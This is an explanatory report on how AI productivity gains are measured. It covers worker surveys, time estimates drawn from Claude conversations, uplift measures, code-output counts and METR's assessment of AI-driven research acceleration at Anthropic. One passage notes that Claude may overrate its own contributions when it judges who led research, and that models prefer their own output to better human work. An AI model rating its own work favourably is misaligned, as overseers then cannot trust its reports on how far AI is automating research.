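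Managers' estimates may be unreliable because managers often don't know which work involved AI. In a survey reported by Euronews (2026), 39% of workers said they had handed in AI-assisted work without mentioning it, and 30% had accepted praise for work that AI had largely produced. People in senior positions may also be more enthusiastic about AI. Gallup found that 21% of leaders called AI's effect on productivity extremely positive, compared with 13% of employees without managerial duties, though leaders also use AI more. Researchers could test METR's advice by asking managers and workers how much AI helped the people in a randomized trial, then comparing their answers with the measured result.

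### What people would give up to keep AI

As another check, METR asked respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. If AI doubles the value of someone's work, they should be willing to give up a lot. The median respondent said 29%. METR considers this broadly consistent with the other answers, but weak evidence.

Claude Opus 4.6 guessed each person's salary from their employer and location. The answers varied enormously, and some people offered to give up more than their estimated pay. The sacrifice was hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by answering high.

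A deeper problem is that most of the value goes to the employer. A salaried programmer whose output doubles with AI would lose little money by giving it up, while a freelancer paid by the project could lose half their income. The 29% therefore can't be converted into a gain in value.

METR suggests asking employers instead how much they would need to be paid for their staff to lose AI and, for comparison, asking workers the same question about other useful tools. It would also like to make the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. People who might lose their tools would have good reason to answer carefully, but the developers who refused to join METR's second trial would probably refuse this too.

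## Time savings estimated from chatbot conversations, and why speed is not value

Workers find it hard to say how long their work would have taken without AI. Researchers can instead have an AI model estimate this from a record of the work. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, did this at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations between the Claude chatbot and people with free or personal paid accounts.

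### From conversations to a figure for the economy

For each conversation, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional with the right skills and background information would need to do what the chatbot had done, and how many minutes the user had spent, including typing questions, reading replies and reviewing the results. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and using it reduced the time by about 80%. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

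Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. For each task, they took the median estimate, which limits the influence of extreme guesses. (Claude sometimes estimated that a programming task would take a person years.)

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they weighted each task by its share of American wages. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If programmers earned 1% of all wages, that task would have a weight of 0.23%. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations counted as unaffected by AI. Tamkin and McCrory combined the savings using Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics for adding up improvements in separate activities:

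gain = sum over all tasks of [share of wages × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)]

METR condenses this sum into one line. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages. They take 80% less time with it, so they work five times as fast:

0.11 × ln 5 = 0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.177

METR gives the result as roughly 17%. Spread over ten years, that is close to Tamkin and McCrory's figure of an extra 1.8% of labor productivity growth per year, which would about double the recent American rate. They assumed that everyone adopts AI within the decade and that the models don't improve, and they say the figure is not a forecast.

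The logarithm builds in an assumption about what people do with the time they save. If they did exactly the same work as before, the affected 11% of their time would shrink to 2.2%. They would finish everything in 91.2% of the original time and could produce about 10% more. The formula assumes instead that they keep spending 11% of their time on these tasks and do five times as many of them, which gives a larger gain. (Strictly, 0.177 on a logarithmic scale is an increase of 19%, but economists often read small logarithmic changes as percentages.)

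### How good the time estimates are

Tamkin and McCrory checked whether Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI depended on the wording of the question, for instance "an employee with appropriate skills" instead of "a skilled professional". On 1,800 conversations, estimates from different wordings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. As with METR's survey answers, this consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

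Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how long 1,000 software tasks took in open-source projects whose developers had recorded the actual times. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. The developers knew the code, while Claude saw only a title and a description. Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and guessed too high more often than too low.

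Such errors change the final figure. If Claude estimates 90 minutes for a task that would really have taken 60, finishing it in 18 minutes saves 70% of the time instead of 80%. The worker is 3.3 times as fast instead of five times, and METR's line gives 13% instead of 17%.

The software tasks tested only the estimate of time without AI. Tamkin and McCrory had no recorded times for the conversations. If someone spends half an hour checking a memo after closing the chat, the transcript doesn't show it, so Claude's estimate of that time is a guess. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that counting this work would make the savings smaller, and on some tasks it could change the conclusion. Experts in OpenAI's GDPval study took more than a quarter as long to review a draft as to do the task by hand, so review time alone rules out an 80% saving.

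METR used a similar method in an estimate published in February 2026, based on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its staff produced in one month. It measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. It counted each window once, even if several agents were running, which avoids the problem of overlapping tasks that affected its second trial. To estimate the time without AI, METR gave GPT-5 a shortened version of each transcript and asked how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful part of the output. It told GPT-5 to exclude failed or abandoned work and the effort of setting up agents.

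By this measure, AI made the seven people about 1.5 to 13 times as fast at the tasks. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running agents in parallel may therefore save a lot of time, though seven people are too few to tell.

METR compared the model's estimates with 34 made by staff and found a correlation of 0.83. This is not directly comparable with Claude's 0.46, because Anthropic compared its model with recorded times, while METR used people's guesses, which may share the model's errors. The model's estimates were also usually higher than the staff's. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had worked on particular days, all of their answers were below the model's central estimate.

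METR treats its figures as a soft upper limit on the benefit, partly because they cover only the hours spent with Claude Code. If a researcher codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends the other four in meetings, the day's work would otherwise have taken 20 hours, so the researcher is 2.5 times as fast overall.

Even 2.5 may be a poor measure of the day's value, because the researcher might never have done 16 hours of coding by hand. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests (proposed code changes) and judged that they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

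### Three measures of uplift

Because of task substitution like this, the same worker can have several uplifts at once. METR distinguishes three, using "old tasks" for what a person would do on a typical day before AI was available and "new tasks" for what they do on a typical day now, including tasks still done by hand.

- **Uplift on old tasks** is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
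- **Uplift on new tasks** is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- **Uplift in value** is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produced without it in the same number of hours.

The first two measure speed, and the speed question in METR's survey asked for the uplift on new tasks. Under some simplifying assumptions, the three have a fixed order:

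uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't help with documents.

| | Time each, without AI | Number per day, without AI | Time each, with AI | Number per day, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 hour | 4 | 1 hour | 4 |
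| Pull requests | 1 hour | 4 | 30 minutes | 8 |

The old tasks, four documents and four pull requests, took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, an uplift of 33% (8/6 = 1.33). The new tasks, four documents and eight pull requests, take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 50% (12/8 = 1.5).

The uplift in value depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Under this formula, each additional pull request is worth less than the one before unless the engineer also writes more documents. If the engineer writes four documents and AI raises the number of pull requests from four to eight, the value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

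The same example shows why the uplift in value lies between the other two. With AI, the engineer could do the old tasks in six hours and use the remaining two to do a third more of each task. That day would be worth 33% more, so an engineer who chooses a different mix of tasks must expect that mix to be worth at least as much. The uplift in value is therefore at least 33%.

Before AI, the new tasks would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of them in an eight-hour day and produced two-thirds of the value. The engineer chose the old tasks instead, so they must have been worth at least that much. The new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old one, which puts the upper limit on uplift at 50%.

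Economists have long used this argument to measure the cost of living, since shoppers buy different things when prices change. METR traces the inequalities to Konüs's 1924 work. Here, the time a task takes corresponds to the price of a good, and AI reduces that time for some tasks.

The gap between the two limits widens when AI changes task times more. In METR's second example, a document takes one hour with or without AI, but a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Under the same formula for value, the engineer gets the most value by spending half the day on each, with or without AI. The engineer then produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request per day without AI, and four of each with it.

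| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the second example, the old tasks took eight hours by hand and would take 4.8 hours with AI. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 24 hours by hand. An engineer who reported being three times as fast would be right about the tasks they now do, but their work would be worth only 2.24 times as much.

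### Cadillac tasks

The gap can become much wider when people take on work they would never have done by hand. METR calls a task that someone does only because AI made it quick a *Cadillac task*. The name fits a comparison in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft by a METR researcher (Cunningham, 2026), which suggests that AI is less like a discount on all cars than like a cut in the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota. Suppose a Toyota costs $30,000 and the price of a Cadillac falls from $80,000 to $30,000. Someone who would have bought the Toyota at the old prices but now buys the Cadillac gains less than $50,000, because the Cadillac was worth less than $50,000 extra to them.

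Time saved can overstate the value AI adds. Suppose a programmer uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 40 hours by hand. If the programmer would have spent at most two hours on it, the agent saved 39 hours of work but added value worth only about one hour.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) explains this with a demand curve, which shows how many tasks of some kind a person would do at each time per task. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the old time and the new one. Multiplying the time saved per task by the number of tasks done before AI underestimates this gain, and multiplying it by the number done now overestimates it. For a Cadillac task, the first estimate is close to zero because the person did hardly any such tasks before, while the second can overstate the gain by any amount.

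One of the two researchers had this experience with personal apps. Building them with earlier AI tools was not worth the effort, but Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain in productivity. Yet the researcher had done almost no personal software development before, which suggests that the apps were worth little compared with the time they would have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks could partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

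Cadillac tasks are not always trivial. According to OpenAI, a marketer who once waited for a web developer can now troubleshoot a website or write a simple script. The marketer might never have done this by hand, so counting the hours it would have taken them greatly overstates the gain. But such an estimate also leaves out the value of no longer waiting for the developer, which could be considerable.

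### When the order breaks down

The order of the three measures depends on several assumptions. The most important is that people know how much time AI saves them, because the value of a day's work is inferred from how they choose to spend the day. METR notes that people base these choices on perceived savings, not real ones, and that the order can reverse if their perceptions are wrong.

Suppose the engineer in the first example needs 75 minutes for a pull request with AI instead of an hour, but believes that AI makes the work faster. The old tasks would now take nine hours instead of eight, so the engineer works 11% more slowly on them. Acting on this belief, the engineer moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests, and produces two documents and 4.8 pull requests. These would take 6.8 hours by hand, so the engineer works 15% more slowly on the new tasks. The uplift on new tasks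 is below the uplift on old tasks, and the uplift in value may not lie between them. The developers in METR's first trial made this kind of mistake when they kept using AI that slowed them down.

The other assumptions are less demanding but can also fail. The proof requires value to grow in proportion to output, so that twice as many documents and pull requests are worth twice as much. It also assumes that people choose their tasks to produce as much value as possible now. Some people instead use AI even though it lowers the value they produce today, because they expect to get better at it, and some employees use it because they feel pressure to show their boss that they do. The measures also depend on how someone divides the day into tasks, and there is no standard method for doing that.

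### Why the 17% could be too low or too high

Tamkin and McCrory weighted the savings by the time people spent on each task before AI. This makes their figure resemble an uplift on old tasks, and METR says one might therefore expect it to be a lower bound on the uplift in value. The logarithm allows for people doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up, but only if those tasks still take up the same share of the day.

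How much more people gain by shifting their time depends on how well one task can replace another. Cunningham calculates how much output rises if AI makes people five times as fast on tasks that took up 10% of their time. If the tasks cannot replace each other at all, output rises by 8.7%. If the shares of time stay constant, it rises by 17.5%. If people can switch fairly easily, it rises by 40%, and if the tasks are perfect substitutes, people spend all their time on the fast ones and output rises by 400%. Without this information, Hulten's theorem is reliable only when the savings are small, and a fivefold speedup saves 80% of the time, which is large.

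In January 2026, Anthropic repeated its calculation on a million conversations and varied some of the assumptions. It also analyzed a million records from businesses that had built Claude into their software.

| Assumption | Extra growth in US labor productivity per year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 points |
| Savings reduced in line with how often Claude succeeds | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Tasks within a job are hard to substitute | 0.7 to 0.9 points |
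| Tasks within a job are easy to substitute | 2.2 to 2.6 points |
| Rarely seen tasks also count | about 5 points |

The range shows that the estimates depend heavily on assumptions beyond the conversation data. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach them, so low substitutability seems more realistic for that job than for a programmer's. The last row also depends on the cutoff for including tasks. Many tasks appear only a few times among a million conversations, and Anthropic excluded those with fewer than 200 observations because this cutoff reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points. The agreement between the two analyses is therefore not independent evidence for the figure.

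METR thinks the 17% is more likely to be too high, because O*NET tasks are broad. One of them covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Someone who asks Claude to write a memo from source material may well get it in a fifth of the time, but this doesn't mean they could do all their old paperwork five times as fast.

Suppose that an office worker spends 11 of every 100 hours on such documents, and Claude could speed up only a fifth of that work. The affected share of hours is then 2.2%, and the formula gives a gain of about 3.5% instead of 17%. The worker might then start requesting many more documents of the kind that Claude writes well, until paperwork again takes 11 hours. Every conversation would show an 80% time saving, and O*NET would show no change in how the worker spends their time, although most of the savings would be on Cadillac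 tasks. METR concludes that, with enough switching of this kind, very large time savings in the logs are compatible with an arbitrarily small increase in value.

A selection effect also inflates the estimate, since people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to speed up most. METR's objections are more convincing than the argument that the figure is too low, because they concern the fivefold speed itself. If that speed is inflated, the figure calculated from it can't be treated as a lower bound. The conversations date from 2025, and AI agents can now take on much longer tasks, so none of this shows what newer models can do.

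### What workers report and what the logs show

All these estimates also depend on matching each conversation to the right task. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat logs with a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers, conducted in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey showed each worker the ten most important O*NET tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which they regularly used AI for. From the answers, the researchers calculated how AI use is distributed over 332 categories of task, and compared this distribution with published data on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

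| | Correlation with the survey, 332 categories | Correlation with the survey, 37 broader categories | Share of AI use in the ten largest of the 332 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.54 | 53% |
| Claude | 0.34 | 0.54 | 46% |
| Copilot | 0.10 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Survey | | | 22% |

The logs also correlate weakly with each other, at 0.38 between ChatGPT and Claude, 0.26 between ChatGPT and Copilot, and 0.08 between Claude and Copilot. The survey and the logs match better on how the categories rank than on their sizes, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.57, because a few very large categories in the logs account for most of the disagreement.

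"Edit written materials or documents" is the largest category in the ChatGPT data, with 15.1% of use, but its share in the survey is 0.1%. Only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists this task, although far more people edit. O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as drafting legal documents or preparing reports. The software that sorts the conversations typically has no information about the user's occupation, so it can't assign the editing to the larger task it belongs to.

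Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to help analyze data for a paper. In O*NET, this belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise". The software might instead classify it as "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which isn't on O*NET's list of tasks for economics professors. The time saved then counts towards other occupations.

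Tamkin and McCrory also matched conversations to O*NET tasks, so their estimate probably contains similar errors. These errors could make the total too high or too low, and they make it harder to trust the breakdown by occupation, such as the finding that software developers account for 19% of the total gain.

The sorting of conversations is not the only reason for the disagreement. Bick and colleagues express the number of chats about a task as a product:

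chats about a task = task's share of all work × share of that work done with AI × chats needed each time

If workers use AI equally often for two equally common tasks, but one takes ten messages and the other takes one, the first will appear ten times as often in a log that counts messages. The ChatGPT data count single messages, while the Claude and Copilot data count whole conversations. The platforms also attract different users, and the ChatGPT and Claude data exclude accounts provided by employers.

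The survey also has weaknesses. It covers only ten tasks per occupation, and it counts a worker who uses AI for a task once a week the same as one who uses it all day. It also relies on people's memories of how they use AI, which can be inaccurate. Its results were stable from one round to the next, but that doesn't rule out errors that people repeat in every round. The low correlations show that the two sources measure different things, but not that the survey is right.

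Unlike chat logs, the survey includes people who don't use AI. Only about two in five detailed tasks have more than 20% of their workers using AI, and none has more than 70%. Some workers use AI for many of their tasks, while others in similar jobs use it for few or none. Tamkin and McCrory's calculation applies the saving on a task to everyone who does it, as if they had all adopted AI. If 30% of workers used AI on the affected 11% of work, and used it as effectively as the people in the logs, METR's line would give a gain of about 5% today instead of 17%.

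Bick and colleagues suggest sorting conversations by basic activities, such as writing or gathering information, which software can recognize without knowing the user's job. The sources agree better at that level. In earlier rounds of the survey, workers used AI most often for writing, as in the ChatGPT logs.

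## Software output, and Anthropic's measures of its own speed-up

Chat logs and surveys show how people use AI. Software companies also have detailed records of what their staff produce, because the systems that store code log every change. A rising number of changes shows a gain in value only if the additional code is as useful as the old code was.

### More code than software

The September 2026 MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. They compared developers who used AI tools with developers who didn't, at several stages between writing code and delivering software.

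| Stage | Developers with AI, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | up to 180% more |
| Projects | 50% more |
| Releases | 30% more |

By the highest figure for coding, developers with AI did 2.8 times as much coding but released only 1.3 times as much software, so each release took more than twice as much coding. The researchers attribute this to AI helping mainly at the start of the process, while people still do most of the later steps.

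Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 30 go into writing code and 70 into deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes writing code three times as fast, the release takes 80 hours, and the team can release 25% more in the same time. Even if writing code took no time, the increase would be only 43%.

If keener developers adopted AI sooner, this selection effect would inflate these figures. But it wouldn't easily explain why the gain shrinks at each stage, unless keen developers tend to write a lot of code and release little of it. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms also found that only part of the gain in coding reached finished software.

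Releases to app stores also rose among developers who adopted AI, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. Downloads are a better measure of value than lines of code, but still an imperfect one. A new app takes time to gain users, and people have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from an older one without raising the total.

### What spending on tokens measures

Some employers measure engineers' AI use instead of their output. AI companies charge by the token, so an employer knows how many tokens each engineer uses. Salesforce has set minimum monthly targets for its engineers' spending on AI, and an employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to be the top user.

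Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, tested whether this spending tracks output at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. They matched the company's log of every request to a coding agent with the commits (saved code changes) of 404 engineers over five weeks in the summer of 2026. They could then compare each engineer's weeks of heavy agent use with the same engineer's weeks of light use, which controls for lasting differences in skill or role.

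A week with twice the usual token use had about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use near the top of the range was 39 to 240 times that near the bottom. The heaviest users were largely the same people throughout, so an engineer's token use mainly reflects how much that person habitually works through agents.

Up to about two-fifths of spending did not vary with the week's output, but those tokens were not necessarily wasted. The researchers also analyzed an anonymous survey of 412 employees, in which 89% of the technical staff's reports on an agent included using it that week for something other than writing code, such as analysis or planning. Engineers also chose how much to use the agents, so a hard problem might raise a week's spending and reduce its commits, which would hide a benefit. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using token counts at most to track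 resources.

Rewarding output instead of spending can also be expensive. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues on a company that ordered its engineers to double the number of code changes they merged. They did, but spending on AI rose at least twentyfold.

### Anthropic's counts, surveys and ratings

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed the 8-times figure in a note in July 2026. Each figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it would also shift if Anthropic changed who writes code.

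Anthropic's staff have reported large gains too. *wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, reports that heavy users gave a median gain of 2 times in an earlier *system card*, the document in which an AI company describes a new model. In March 2026, the median in a staff survey was 4 times as much output. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls on the messaging app Slack in October, staff said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The models improved between these surveys, but the questions and the people answering also changed, so the rise from 2 to 12 is not a reliable trend.

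In May 2026, METR criticized an Anthropic staff survey on how people used its models. Anthropic had cited the survey in its February risk report as evidence that the chance of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. It also cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

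Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which could matter in a small survey. If a company asked 15 people whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 14 said no while one didn't answer, reporting that all 15 said no would hide the possibility that one person thought it could. METR agreed with the report's conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report.

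Anthropic's third measure uses ratings by its own models instead of employees' judgments. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated from these ratings that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

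The share depends on what a model classifies as leading, and Claude may be biased toward its own contributions. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Even an accurate share would not measure speed, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding it up, or lead mostly work that nobody would have done otherwise.

### From 8 times the code to 2.8 times the research

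Kwa's note estimates how much more research the additional code represents. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, along with planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. Kwa started from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of the values people had told Kwa were reasonable. Output is then the square root of the product of code and other work, the same formula that METR used for the engineer who wrote documents and pull requests. If code increases 8-fold and other work stays the same, output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

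The result depends heavily on β, and Kwa is very uncertain about its value. The formula gives 1.9 times as much output if researchers spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 times as much if they spent 70%.

Kwa also tested what happens if code and other work don't combine as this formula assumes. They might be *complements*, like left and right shoes, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, or *substitutes*, like butter and margarine. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula, lower for complements and higher for substitutes.

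| Elasticity | Coding speed with AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes because every case has to match the same code count. If the two kinds of work are complements, researchers move time away from coding as it gets faster. They must then have become extremely fast at coding to produce 8 times as much code in the little time left, and they also gain from the time freed for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of their day coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code.

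Kwa points out that this agreement is partly a coincidence. The effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4 times (e squared), and 8 is close to that. If code output had risen 40 times, the same formulas would give estimates from 3.6 times as much research for an elasticity of 0.5 to 11 times as much for an elasticity of 2. The method therefore becomes much less precise as code output grows.

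Kwa's basic model treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would be costly. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

### When a line of code is worth less

The estimate of 2.8 assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, and that researchers divide their time well. Kwa identifies three plausible ways this could be wrong.

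AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first developer trial, ten developers worked on issues both with and without AI. They added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per issue when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83, which would reduce the 8-times figure to about 4.4.

Researchers may also write barely useful code for *Cadillac tasks*, which people take on only because AI makes them quick. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web interface for watching long agent runs and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa imagines such code being worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If half of the new code is worth a tenth as much, the 8-fold figure again shrinks to 4.4.

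The third problem is badly allocated time. Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day on coding and four on everything else, but now codes for six hours because it has become more fun. If AI makes coding 5.3 times as fast, the researcher writes 8 times as much code but does half as much of everything else. By the formula, total output only doubles, since √(8 × 0.5) = 2. Keeping to four hours of each would have raised output to 2.3 times its original level, with less code.

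| Assumption | Useful code | Other work | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 times | unchanged | 2.8 times |
| AI's code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times | unchanged | 2.1 times |
| Half of the code is worth a tenth as much | 4.4 times | unchanged | 2.1 times |
| Too much time spent on coding | 8 times | halved | 2.0 times |
| All three problems | 2.4 times | halved | 1.1 times |

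Any one of these problems would bring the estimate down to about 2, and all three together would leave almost no gain. Kwa thinks the problems are unlikely to have effects this large. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and Kwa's impression is that the newest models don't write much wordier code than the previous ones, so longer code can't explain most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times.

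Kwa also argues that barely useful code must have some value. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at such a task, they wouldn't spend an hour on it unless the result was worth at least an hour of their normal coding. But this assumes that people divide their time well, which is in doubt. Replying to Kwa's note on LessWrong, one reader wrote that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

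The formula also leaves out any help AI gives with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Overall, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind this estimate. Anthropic could narrow the range with data it may already have, such as how its researchers divide their time.

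### Why a company speeds up less than its researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. Researchers could still be producing more than twice as much, since progress also depends on testing their ideas on a limited supply of computer chips. A researcher who designs three experiments a day instead of one may have to wait to run them.

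Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to account for this:

pace of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With the same computing power, researchers who produce 2.83 times as much multiply the pace by only 1.77. To double the pace, they would need to produce 3.5 times as much.

The same formula suggests that Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains. If they had really been 4 times as productive in March, as the median answer indicated, the company would have been moving 2.1 times as fast. A month later, it reported a speed-up well short of 2 times. Alternatively, the formula could be wrong or the staff who answered could be untypical.

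*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the gap between the researchers' speed-up and the company's is even wider. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in its assessment of Anthropic. AI models improve through better methods and more training compute. If training compute grows only as fast as before, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total pace.

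Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, finding them two to three times as fast requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast, the square of that speed-up. A faster pace also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to sustain a doubling of the pace.

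Cotra notes that this is close to the figure of 12 times from the Slack polls. But the match doesn't add much support, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, rather than starting from each researcher's output. Its staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data.

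The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organization that designed the index. METR fitted one trend to the scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the second period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

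That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains, and not the choices METR made in its analysis.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times |

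METR also based its overall judgment on evidence it could not publish. Most but not all of the team shared that judgment, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

The index also covers only work with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this makes it unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. Models may be improving twice as fast on problems that a computer can grade and more slowly on choosing which problems to work on.

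### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times its earlier level, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and the company's staff did not agree on a figure.

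This is the weakest part of the public evidence because it relies on a before-and-after comparison. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Another possible explanation is a change in how Anthropic trains its models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced *reasoning models*, which they train to work through a problem step by step before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's acceleration was about as large but came only in late 2025, so it may be the result of the same change in training,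 made later.

If Anthropic was partly catching up, that could also explain why progress sped up more for its own models (1.9) than for all developers (1.4). METR suggests two other reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The acceleration might also have been a single jump with the Mythos models, which were much more capable than their predecessors. According to Mowshowitz, the data on public models alone fit this explanation, but the newer internal models make it much less plausible, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

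dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data well. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. All these readings leave a lasting acceleration, but they differ in when it began and how much of it AI could have caused.

### Evidence that readers cannot check

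METR's other evidence might distinguish between these explanations, but most of it isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

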